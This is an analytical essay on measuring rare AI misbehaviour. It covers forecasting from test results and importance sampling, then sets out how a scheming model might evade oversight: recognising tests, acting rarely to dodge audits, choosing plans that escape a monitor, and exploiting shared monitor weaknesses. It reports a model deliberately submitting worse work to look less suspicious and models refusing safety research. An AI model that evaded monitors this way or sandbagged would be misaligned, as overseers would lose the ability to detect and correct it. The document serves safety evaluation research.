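The line did better on all three measures, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So the method usually gives the right order of magnitude but occasionally goes badly wrong, and developers with a single forecast can't easily tell whether theirs is one of the bad ones.

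Larger tests reduced the average error for the worst-query risk, from about 2.0 with 100 test inputs to 1.3 with 1,000. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten.

A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The fitted line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes this partly to how the method ranks the highest scores, which makes the line rise too fast on average.

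The behaviour-frequency forecasts instead used the probability of one informative keyword given the start of the fixed sentence, because the probability of the full sentence was usually too small to cross any threshold. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues forecast from 1,000 inputs to as many as 500,000. They had only 100,000 inputs per substance, so they sampled the larger deployments with repeats, which makes the "true" risk in the comparison slightly too low. An error of 20 times in aggregate risk can easily change a decision, since a forecast of 1% could mean an actual risk of 0.05% or 20%.

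A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku did use repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 inputs, and 500 for some substances, and counted an output as harmful if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast would have given an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. The 0.17 is much lower than the 1.7 in the main experiment, but the two are hard to compare because a hundred samples can't register a p much below 1%, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten, and because the largest deployment had only 10,000 inputs. The forecast gave warning in three-quarters of the cases where the highest p was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the deployment.

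### Forecasts of misaligned actions

The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to scheming. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. The questions covered power-seeking (41 questions), self-preservation (33) and self-exfiltration (33), in which a model moves its weights or other important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown needed for an update.

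The questions stayed the same while the system prompt varied. A system prompt is the standing instruction a business gives a model to set it up for its own application. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for 21 fields of work, in 15 tones. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

The line's forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. These errors are differences in probability, so if a forecast of 40% had a typical error, the actual value would be 35% or 45%. They cannot be compared with the powers of ten in the misuse table. The 0.05 average includes questions on which some test prompt had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On questions where none had, which is when a developer most needs a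 forecast, the error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into a single score for each system prompt, the baseline's absolute error was slightly smaller, at 0.06 against 0.07 for the line.

The line had a clearer advantage for the behaviour frequency, here the share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer more likely than not. Its average error was 1.05 powers of ten, against 4.10 for the baseline. This measure matters for deployment because a system prompt applies to every conversation in an application. If one prompt in 50,000 makes the misaligned answer likely, that prompt may affect thousands of users of the same product.

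Jones and colleagues did not estimate aggregate risk for misaligned actions. They reasoned that a model with two options can take the more likely one every time, so it never has to give the unlikely answer. An agent that carries out long tasks is not limited to a few options, and small chances of misaligned actions could add up as they did for misuse.

More importantly for scheming, these experiments did not test evasion. The model chose an answer openly, with no monitor to get past and no act to carry out. Jones and colleagues also warn that answers to a small set of artificial questions may not match behaviour on more open-ended prompts. Their results are evidence that a misaligned preference can follow a predictable pattern across system prompts, but they do not estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed.

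In principle, a tester could apply the same method to a test like SHADE-Arena by varying the setting of each task, running each setting many times and recording how often the model finishes the side task without being flagged. Testing 1,000 settings 100 times each would take 100,000 agent runs, and would still not show how often a deployed model would choose to make an attempt without being instructed to.

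### The match between test and deployment

The method assumes that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail. Users find new applications for a model, and people who want to misuse it change their approach when something doesn't work. Jones and colleagues assumed no such adaptation in their experiments. The reply is that past traffic should represent future traffic reasonably well for many kinds of risk. A developer can draw test inputs from earlier conversations or from a small trial release.

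Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have since checked a version of this reply on real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user message and had the next model write the response. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these responses with the rate after that model's release. Across three releases and 20 categories of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

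Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They had predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the actual figure was 35.2. They found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems around the model, such as the tools it could use, rather than from changes in users' conversations. If the simulated environment had matched the real one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

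This supports Jones and colleagues on the stability of ordinary chat traffic, at least between similar models released a few months apart. It also means that "the same distribution" has to cover the model's surroundings as well as the words it receives. Those surroundings matter a great deal for a scheming agent because they determine what it can tamper with and who is watching. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better in most categories where the rate changed by half or more.

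Even with stable traffic, a small test can miss a rare kind of input, and the line then describes only the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, so its cautious bias on the misuse inputs doesn't extend to all inputs.

Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond a test, because they needed to measure the true result for comparison. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion would be six orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation. The forecast errors in their misuse data grew fairly slowly with the size of the deployment, but the data stop at 90,000 inputs for the worst-query risk and 500,000 for the aggregate risk.

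They also propose continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest p among the inputs received so far and update the line as new ones arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and reduce the problem of changing traffic. But the model would already be in use, so the updated forecasts would be little help against an irreversible harm.

Another option is to search for inputs that bring out the behaviour, or to train the model to show it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find inputs no user would ever send, and can miss dangerous ones if it covers the wrong inputs. Finding an input that brings out the behaviour shows that it is possible, but the aggregate risk depends on how often it would happen.

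### A cheaper way to estimate small probabilities

All of this depends on knowing p for each test input, and measuring a small p takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Jones and colleagues avoided the need for so many samples by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with far fewer samples.

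They began by measuring how much ordinary tests miss. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no jailbreak added, and gave them to five small models with safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 by random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
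|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. The second column may be somewhat too high, because even a very good judge will make mistakes over so many tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that errors were rarer than this, at least on its answers. If the errors were spread evenly across requests, the judge can't have wrongly flagged many more than one harmless answer in 50,000.

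Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time by using importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from this version, where harmful ones are common, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The average weight over all the samples, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model.

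Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 1/1,000, and the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives a p of one in 10,000. In practice the weights differ, sometimes by a lot, and a few large ones can largely determine the estimate.

The unsafe version therefore has to misbehave often while staying close to the original. If it differs too much, it produces answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimates become noisy. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer. They choose the best settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply them to all the requests.

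The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour that don't need a harmful request, excessive agreement with the user and invented facts, though it was tested on only two models and 20 questions for each. Its advantage over direct sampling was greatest for the rarest misbehaviour.

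The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues report some estimates far below one in 10,000, including one of about five in a trillion, and 10,000 direct samples can't confirm them. These estimates may be right, but the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from less extreme cases.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had used importance sampling on a related problem. They searched for inputs that lead small models to a rare output when the model always gives its most likely answer. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both did better than plain random sampling. Angell and colleagues instead hold the input fixed and look for rare answers to it, so their method provides the p required for Jones and colleagues' line.

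A value of p estimated for one input may not hold for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok 3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. On a set of 100 requests, with 100 tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of their worst rewrites.

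This is a strong argument for adding up risk over many inputs, because a test with one wording of each request could miss almost all of the risk. It also makes the risk harder to add up, since the test has to include enough different wordings to represent what users will send. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst-query risk among the other 70%. But they appear to have split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have closely resembled one in the first. They also used the measured probabilities directly, without extrapolating, so they did not test forecasts for a much larger deployment.

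The method needs access to a model's weights, so companies can use it on their own commercial models but most outside testers cannot. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does not need the weights, and reports estimates for ten models with public weights and two leading commercial models. However, these estimates were for excessive use of resources rather than covert behaviour.

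None of these studies estimated the probability of scheming. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. They describe how to extend the method to longer exchanges by multiplying the weights from each step, but over hundreds of steps the product could vary enormously, and the method might no longer reduce the number of samples needed. The unsafe version would also have to scheme in the ways the original would. If it misbehaved openly instead, the samples would contain few of the covert acts that matter, and the estimate would usually be too low.

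The risk estimate also depends on the judge recognizing harm, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable enough misaligned system could do harm that evades detection. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a better judge can correct missed cases. A scheming model, however, would try to make the judge miss harm, and the better it was at this, the lower its estimated risk would be.

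## The view that no measured rate is enough because the model chooses when to act

Pass@k and aggregate risk treat attempts as random draws. For pass@k, the tester decides which task the model attempts and how often, while for aggregate risk, every input has a fixed probability of producing the behaviour. A scheming model would have some control over when and how often it misbehaved. It could wait for a favourable moment, behave well whenever it suspected a test, or misbehave so rarely that a test of ordinary size never recorded a case.

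Suppose nine opportunities in ten give a model a 10% chance of succeeding unnoticed, and the tenth gives it a 90% chance. A tester who tells the model to act on all of them will measure an average success rate of 18%, which was also Opus 4.6's score on the side-task test. A model that could recognise the good opportunities and act only on those would have a 90% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. More test runs would make the 18% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 90%. The model would have to pass up nine opportunities for each one it took, but that is a small disadvantage in a deployment with millions of episodes.

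Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview depends partly on the model being unable to choose well when to act. Anthropic believes the model may be able to do everything required by the routes to harm that the company lists, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The company therefore asks whether the model could act covertly and get things right without practice, which includes judging opportunities carefully and acting only at the right moments. Anthropic had no test designed to measure this, so it adapted others.

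### Tests that a model can recognise

METR (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. In its February report, Anthropic called this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, because a model that reliably recognised tests and acted differently in them would make the results unrepresentative.

A model that chooses when to act can have a much lower rate of misbehaviour in tests than in deployment. For example, a model might misbehave in one of every 10,000 episodes that it believes are real. Suppose it mistakes one test run in 1,000 for real use. It also recognises only half of its real episodes as real, and behaves well in the rest in case they are tests. It would then misbehave in one in ten million test runs and one in 20,000 real episodes. A tester with a million runs would probably see no cases, since the expected number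 is 0.1, but ten million real episodes would contain about 500.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts require test inputs and deployment inputs to come from the same distribution. A model that recognises tests can break this requirement even if the tester copies the users' words exactly, because something else in the surroundings may reveal that it is a test.

AISI has tried to remove such clues by building a more realistic set-up around its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI found that models could then no longer reliably tell real deployment data from similar tasks run inside the set-up. When prompted, however, they could still reliably tell its alignment tests from harmless deployment data, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. AISI found no sabotage by any model, although Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do certain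 safety research.

In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage the research, and both refused to help far less often than earlier models. But all the models could still recognise the tests when prompted, so AISI could not rule out that this affected their behaviour. It had also tested only a limited number of scenarios.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not check for tests in its ordinary work, or act differently if it notices one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about being tested about as much as Opus 4.5 did, and that this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse. This is some evidence that awareness of testing changes measured rates, but it concerns compliance with harmful requests rather than covert action.

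Anthropic took several steps to make its tests of Opus 4.6 more realistic. It gave the model the real instructions and tools of Claude Code in many scenarios, based some scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company, and filtered out messages that looked artificial. It also altered the model's internal activations to suppress features that might make the model think it was being tested, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this change. It also examined data from real use by staff and by outside users who had agreed to share their conversations. Anthropic concluded that it was managing the problem adequately for models of this ability, but expected the problem to get harder.

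More realistic tests can reduce the risk even if they never catch an attempt, because a model that acts only when it is certain it is in deployment will miss many real opportunities if tests and deployment look alike. If the model in the example could recognise only 1% of real episodes with enough confidence to act, the 500 cases in deployment would fall to ten. But this depends on the model being cautious, and ten successful acts could still be too many.

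### Acts too rare for a test to catch

A model might also misbehave at random, but so rarely that a test of ordinary size would probably miss it. Aggregate risk can in principle account for this if the rate is the same in tests and deployment. This would be hard for the model, because its instances would have to keep to such a low rate without a shared count of how often they had already acted.

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) described a test of this ability called Subversion Strategy. In each round of a simple game, the model decided whether to produce an output that stood for sabotage. It won if it did so at least once and never in a round that the overseer audited. The overseer audited 10% of the rounds, and the model made each decision with no memory of the other rounds.

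A player that acted at the ideal constant rate, with no information about which rounds the overseer audited, would win about 70% of games of any length. Claude Opus 4 did much worse. Without written reasoning, it won 7.2% of games with 100 rounds and none with 500, 1,000 or 5,000. With written reasoning, it won 35% of the 100-round games and none of the 1,000-round games. A loss could mean either that the model never acted or that it acted in an audited round, and the difference matters to a developer who hopes that failures will expose the model.

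In another version of the game, the model saw a sample message in each round. The audited rounds used messages from evaluations, which were fairly easy to tell from the real user messages in the other rounds. In games of 5,000 rounds, without written reasoning, Opus 4 won 75.3%, compared with 6.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 had won none of the long games without sample messages. So for Opus 4, at least in this game, recognising tests was a much greater advantage than controlling how often it acted.

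These scores may underestimate what the model could do, because Anthropic gave it the task without any further effort to bring out its best performance. Opus 4 also did considerably worse than Sonnet 3.7 in the version without clues, which Anthropic said cast some doubt on the results. (It speculated that training doesn't directly improve the ability to act rarely, so a more capable model need not be better at it.)

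By February 2026, the test had become less informative. Anthropic reported that it had no confidence in the value of the results and that Opus 4.6 was "clearly under-elicited", meaning that the testers had not got the model's best performance. The report gave no score, and a low one would not have been reassuring.

The April update on Mythos Preview also tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could match the requested rate when the test gave them explicit help, while Mythos Preview acted too rarely in one of these conditions. In more realistic conditions without the help, all the models' rates fell to about zero. The test was easier than real scheming would be, because the models could reason openly about their decisions without a monitor flagging this as suspicious.

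Anthropic concluded that models probably cannot keep to a chosen low rate under realistic conditions. This evidence is better than the February result, partly because staff read many of the transcripts. They found that the models tended to second-guess themselves whenever they reasoned that they should act, which explains the low rates without deliberate underperformance. But the conclusion applies only to a model that sets out to act at a chosen rate. A model that misbehaves only in response to some unusual situation would also misbehave rarely, without needing any skill at controlling its rate. In its February report, Anthropic assumes that Opus 4.6 may have undiscovered rare misbehaviour of this kind.

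### A model that waits for months

A model that takes no harmful action until it expects to succeed is the hardest case for any test. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle decide that it must not get caught, and then either not act or act only in ways that stay unnoticed over many months of public use. Its good behaviour in high-stakes work would then not be enough evidence that its goals were safe.

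Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to the frontier of February 2026. Its main reason was that models would probably not carry out such a strategy well from the start. Earlier or less capable models with similar goals should have tried it and made mistakes, and Anthropic would have seen some of these failures. Limited work on the models' internal activity also reassured Anthropic.

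Experiments with deliberately misaligned models support this somewhat. In one, Anthropic used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. Models that Anthropic trained to lie about certain information also tended to admit it when pressed. If secrecy is this hard to produce on purpose, it seems less likely to appear by accident. However, these experiments mainly used models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than Opus 4.6.

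Two months later, in the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic again said that a patient strategy without earlier failures was very unlikely, but now only for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. It based this on those models' limited ability to act covertly. Mythos Preview was more capable, and Anthropic relied on other evidence for it, including tests of its ability to keep secrets.

The argument from earlier failures is strong if ability increases in small steps, because each model then resembles one that people have already watched for months. A large jump could skip the stage at which a model has the goal but lacks the skill to hide it. The argument also depends on people recognising an early failure as an attempt at scheming rather than an over-eager mistake.

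Events after release have also influenced Anthropic's ratings. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low" in August. Those incidents are evidence that its models sometimes misbehave visibly, but they can't show whether another model is waiting to act.

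### Choosing among plans in private

A model can also be selective without waiting. Suppose it considers ten plans for the same act and carries out the one it rates highest. An observer sees one attempt, but the model's chance of success is its best-of-10 score, which depends on how well it can judge its own plans.

If a model has ten plans, each with an independent 18% chance of working, it would succeed 18% of the time by choosing at random. If it always picked a working plan when there was one, it would succeed 86% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the ten works. Most models would fall between these two. In the table, the model picks at random from the plans it approves, or from all ten if it approves none.

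| Working plans it approves | Failing plans it approves | Chance that the chosen plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as failing plans | Same share as working plans | 18% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 10% | 59% |
| 100% | 0% | 86% |

More plans help a perfect judge a lot but an imperfect one only a little, because an imperfect judge also wrongly approves more of them. With a hundred plans, the perfect judge would succeed almost every time, while the judges in the two middle rows would succeed about 31% and 64% of the time. A model that could generate endless plans but couldn't tell which would escape notice would gain little from them. It could even succeed less than 18% of the time if it systematically preferred plans that were easy to detect.

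The clearest evidence on how well models judge their own chances comes from the Mythos Preview update. Anthropic told the model to be careful and to attempt a side task only if it was confident of finishing it unnoticed. With the prompt that worked best, the model attempted only one of SHADE-Arena's tasks and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts, a significantly higher rate than without the instruction. But on Minimal-LinuxBench, a second test that Anthropic thinks better represents its own use of the model, the same prompt made the model attempt fewer tasks and succeed in a smaller share of them.

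The first result could be luck, as Anthropic says, or SHADE-Arena may make it easier for a model to judge its chances. Even if we take the result at face value, a model that was supposed to act only when confident failed about two times in three. On the second test, being selective made its attempts worse.

Older models were not good at this either. While testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic tried several ways of getting the model to consider whether an attempt was worthwhile before carrying out its plan. None improved its results, and the model very rarely held back. Anthropic suspected that it had too much to think about and concentrated on the attack itself.

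In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Codex wrote a hundred programs, and choosing among them by the model's own probabilities brought only about a sixth of the gain that a perfect choice would have. Current models are far more capable than Codex and may judge programs much better. But a programmer can run a program to see if it works, while a scheming model usually can't try a plan on the real monitor without risking exposure.

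The 18% on the side-task test may already include some selection, since the model could consider several approaches within one run, so the 86% figure for ten plans may count some of that selection twice. A monitor may also be able to detect selection. A model that compared ten plans in written reasoning would give the monitor ten chances to notice, and plans complicated enough to need written reasoning are hard to compare without it. Anthropic argues that models can do only limited step-by-step thinking outside their written reasoning. The 86% also assumes that the plans fail independently, but plans from the same model may well share a flaw.

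### Whether a scheming model would have passed too

A clean assessment is evidence against scheming only if a scheming model would probably have done worse. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this point about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but said very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card, because a deceptive model might have produced the same observations.

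Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming, and that a harmless model always passes the assessment. If a scheming model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the 5% to only 4.5%. If it would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to 0.5%. How much a pass lowers the estimate therefore depends on how well a scheming model could hide, which the pass itself does not show.

In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism of Google DeepMind's safety reports for two more recent models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. The reports had concluded that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Westover and Kaufman argued that the reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control of the models. They could be right even if both models are safe, because their criticism is about what the reports prove.

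Redwood's blog also questioned whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains on its models' written reasoning. Training that penalises bad thoughts in the reasoning may teach a model to leave them out, which would make a clean result weaker evidence. Anthropic had a similar problem when an error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring system in 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

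The best reply is a separate test of the model's ability to hide. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model received a secret password and an automated investigator tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models kept the password reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview went undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. A model that can't keep a password secret would probably struggle to hide a goal through months of use and many tests.

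Anthropic points out that these tests may be unrealistically hard for the model in one respect, because the secret is in the instructions, which may make the model more likely to mention it. A goal that came from training would not be written down, and the model might be able to pursue it without putting it into words.

A model could also do badly on these tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because scores on the side-task tests have risen plausibly from one generation to the next, and a model would have to fake its score precisely to fit that pattern. A version of Mythos Preview that had learned to comply with harmful requests did no better on SHADE-Arena, so ordinary reluctance probably wasn't holding the score down. However, Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview on both the password and rare-action tests, which surprised Anthropic. In one transcript from a test of research ability,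 Mythos Preview also deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. This is weak evidence of a general habit, but it shows that a model can lower its score on purpose.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts the objection in general but not for Mythos itself. He argues that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations using a relatively simple strategy, if it settled on one during training without anyone noticing. But given the evidence so far, he is confident that Mythos is as aligned as Anthropic thinks. Because his argument depends on nobody noticing during training, a developer's best chance to catch such a model may come before the final assessment begins.

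### Errors in the scoring

A measured rate can mislead even if the model isn't hiding anything, because it depends on what the scorer counts. A scorer that counts only covert acts gives the same zero to a model that openly objects to a harmful plan as to one that ignores the plan. That zero is a correct count of covert acts, but it doesn't show that the model didn't respond. A scorer can also make a harmless model look dangerous. For example, if it checks an output file before the model has written to it, it may record the missing entries as a violation. If this happened in 5% of runs, the scorer would report about 50 cases of scheming in 1,000 runs of a model that had never schemed, and more runs would make the wrong figure look more certain.

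Anthropic's assessments contain examples of both problems. In one exercise, a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four deliberately misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The reviewers also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the four ordinary versions used for comparison, because of how Anthropic had trained them. Without the comparison, the reviewers could have mistaken some of what they saw for evidence of the planted misalignment. On the other hand, Vending-Bench 2, a test that wasn't meant to measure alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had no reason to expect from its main alignment assessment.

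These errors are a reason to check the scorer, not to give up on measuring. Testers can have people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scorer's verdicts, count open objections separately from inaction, and run the same test on a model known to be harmless. The review of the rare-action transcripts shows why this is worthwhile, since the score alone could not have distinguished a model that was bad at the task from one that was pretending to be bad at it. Even a tester who reads every transcript will learn little about a model that recognised the test and decided not to act, unless it wrote down its reasons.

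## Whether repeated attempts are independent of one another

Even a correctly scored test can mislead if someone turns its average into a long-run risk by assuming that attempts are independent. Two attempts are independent if the result of one tells us nothing about the chance that the other succeeds. This can fail because situations differ in difficulty, so a model that has failed once is probably facing a hard one. It can also fail because many attempts depend on the same thing, such as a monitor. (Instances that exchange information would be a further cause.)

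### Three ways to average 10%

The table shows the chance of at least one success on a task. The first two rows are the two models described earlier, which both average 10%, and the third is a model whose chances vary more gradually between tasks.

| Chances behind the 10% average | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| A tenth of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
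| Chances follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution | 10% | 26% | 37% |

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how probabilities vary. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b), which is 10% here. When a is small, many tasks have a chance close to zero. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, about half the tasks have a chance below one in 1,000, and about 8% have a chance above one half.

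If every earlier attempt at a task has failed, the chance that attempt i succeeds is a/(a + b + i − 1), or 0.1/i in this example. It starts at 10%, drops to 5% after one failure and 3.3% after two, and is 1% on the tenth attempt. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.967 × … × 0.99, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one success. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the task was hard from the start, not because the task gets harder. So the attempts are independent for someone who knows the task's true chance of success, but not for someone who knows only the average.

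*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains why, when tasks differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates pass@k. The formula is concave in p, so each increase in p adds less than the one before. An easy task that would succeed within a few tries anyway gains little from a higher p, and it can't make up for a task that almost never succeeds. For a single task, Chen and colleagues showed that the same calculation gives too low a result.

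Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, used a Beta distribution to derive a formula for pass@k, and found that it fitted published results for several language models on difficult maths and coding tasks. Levi also tried a different explanation, in which attempts are correlated and each new one counts for less than the last. Here k attempts count as only 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ independent ones, and a larger κ makes later attempts count for less. With κ = 1, ten attempts count as 2.9 and fifty count as 4.5. If a single attempt had a 10% chance of success on every task, the model would succeed at least once on 27% of tasks within ten attempts and on 38% within fifty, almost the same as in the Beta example.

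Levi found that both versions could match the published curves, so we can't tell from a good fit which explanation is right. The difference matters when a model can abandon a failed attempt and try a different task. If tasks vary in difficulty, a new task restores the original 10% chance. If the model fails repeatedly because it keeps repeating the same wrong approach, it may well use that approach on the new task too.

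### Retrying one situation or meeting fresh ones

Now suppose the model makes each attempt in a new situation, drawn at random from all the situations it could meet. Before we know which one it will get, its chance of failing is one minus the average. The draws don't affect one another, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − mean)^k

If each attempt takes place in a new, independently drawn situation, the chance of at least one success depends only on the number of attempts and the mean chance of success per attempt. With a mean of 10%, it is 65% after ten attempts, whether the chance is the same in every situation, follows a Beta distribution, or is 100% in some situations and 0% in the rest.

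Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, studied this difference as a way to save computing power. They compared retrying one problem until it is solved with moving to another problem after every failure. They proved that, for a large pool of problems, moving on solves at least as many with the same number of attempts, whatever the spread of difficulty. In the Beta example, moving on takes ten attempts per success on average, while staying with each problem takes an infinite number on average because a few problems are so hard.

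The formula s/(s + d) for success before detection assumed the same s on every attempt, which is reasonable for fresh situations but not for retries. The table shows how much this can matter in the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, assuming the monitor detects the same share of failures, q, in easy and hard situations. The long-run chance of success before detection is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9q) if each attempt is in a fresh situation, and (1 − q^0.1)/(1 − q) if the model keeps retrying the same situation.

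| Failures that someone detects and acts on | Retrying one situation | Fresh situations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
| One in ten | 23% | 53% |
| One in a hundred | 37% | 92% |

If every failure leads to detection, the model gets only one try, so it doesn't matter whether attempts are independent. When detection is weak, it matters a lot, because a model that can abandon a bad opportunity unnoticed is much more dangerous than one that has to keep working on the same obstacle.

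Attempts that face the same defence are not independent, even when each situation is new. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's monitor can't detect a certain kind of act. In that case half of all attempts succeed, and otherwise none do. The average success rate is again 10%, but the chance of at least one success can't exceed 20% no matter how many attempts the model makes, because there is an 80% chance that the monitor stops them all.

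The shared defence makes repeated success more likely, though. A plan that needs 20 successes in 50 attempts would have far less than a one-in-a-million chance of working if each attempt had an independent 10% chance. With the shared monitor, the plan's chance is about 19%, because all the attempts benefit from the same weakness. This is worrying for sandbagging, which needs many successful acts. Assuming independence would badly understate the risk of many successes, although it would overstate the risk of at least one success.

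Testing with the same monitor would resolve most of the uncertainty in this example, since the score would be near either 50% or zero. The uncertainty remains if the test uses a different monitor from the deployment, or if the monitor changes later. If a monitor breaks down occasionally, rather than having a permanent weakness, a model that spreads its attempts over a year will probably make some during a breakdown, so the chance of at least one success keeps rising with the length of the deployment.

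A deployed model would mostly encounter new situations, because its users bring different tasks, files and tools. For an act that the model could carry out in any of them, the risk that it does so at least once therefore depends much more on the average probability of the act across situations in deployment than on how much that probability varies. In the earlier example of 1,000 very unequal inputs, the formula 1 − (1 − mean)^1,000 gives 32%, close to the actual aggregate risk of 34%.

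Some acts would be closer to retrying one situation. A model trying to copy its weights out of a particular company's network would face the same limits on outgoing data each time, whichever user it was working for. Even in ordinary episodes, many attempts would face the same monitor, and the instances would share the same weights and so the same weaknesses. A deployed model would therefore most likely face fresh situations but shared defences. The formula for fresh situations is a good starting point for this case, but it treats the episodes as more independent than they are.

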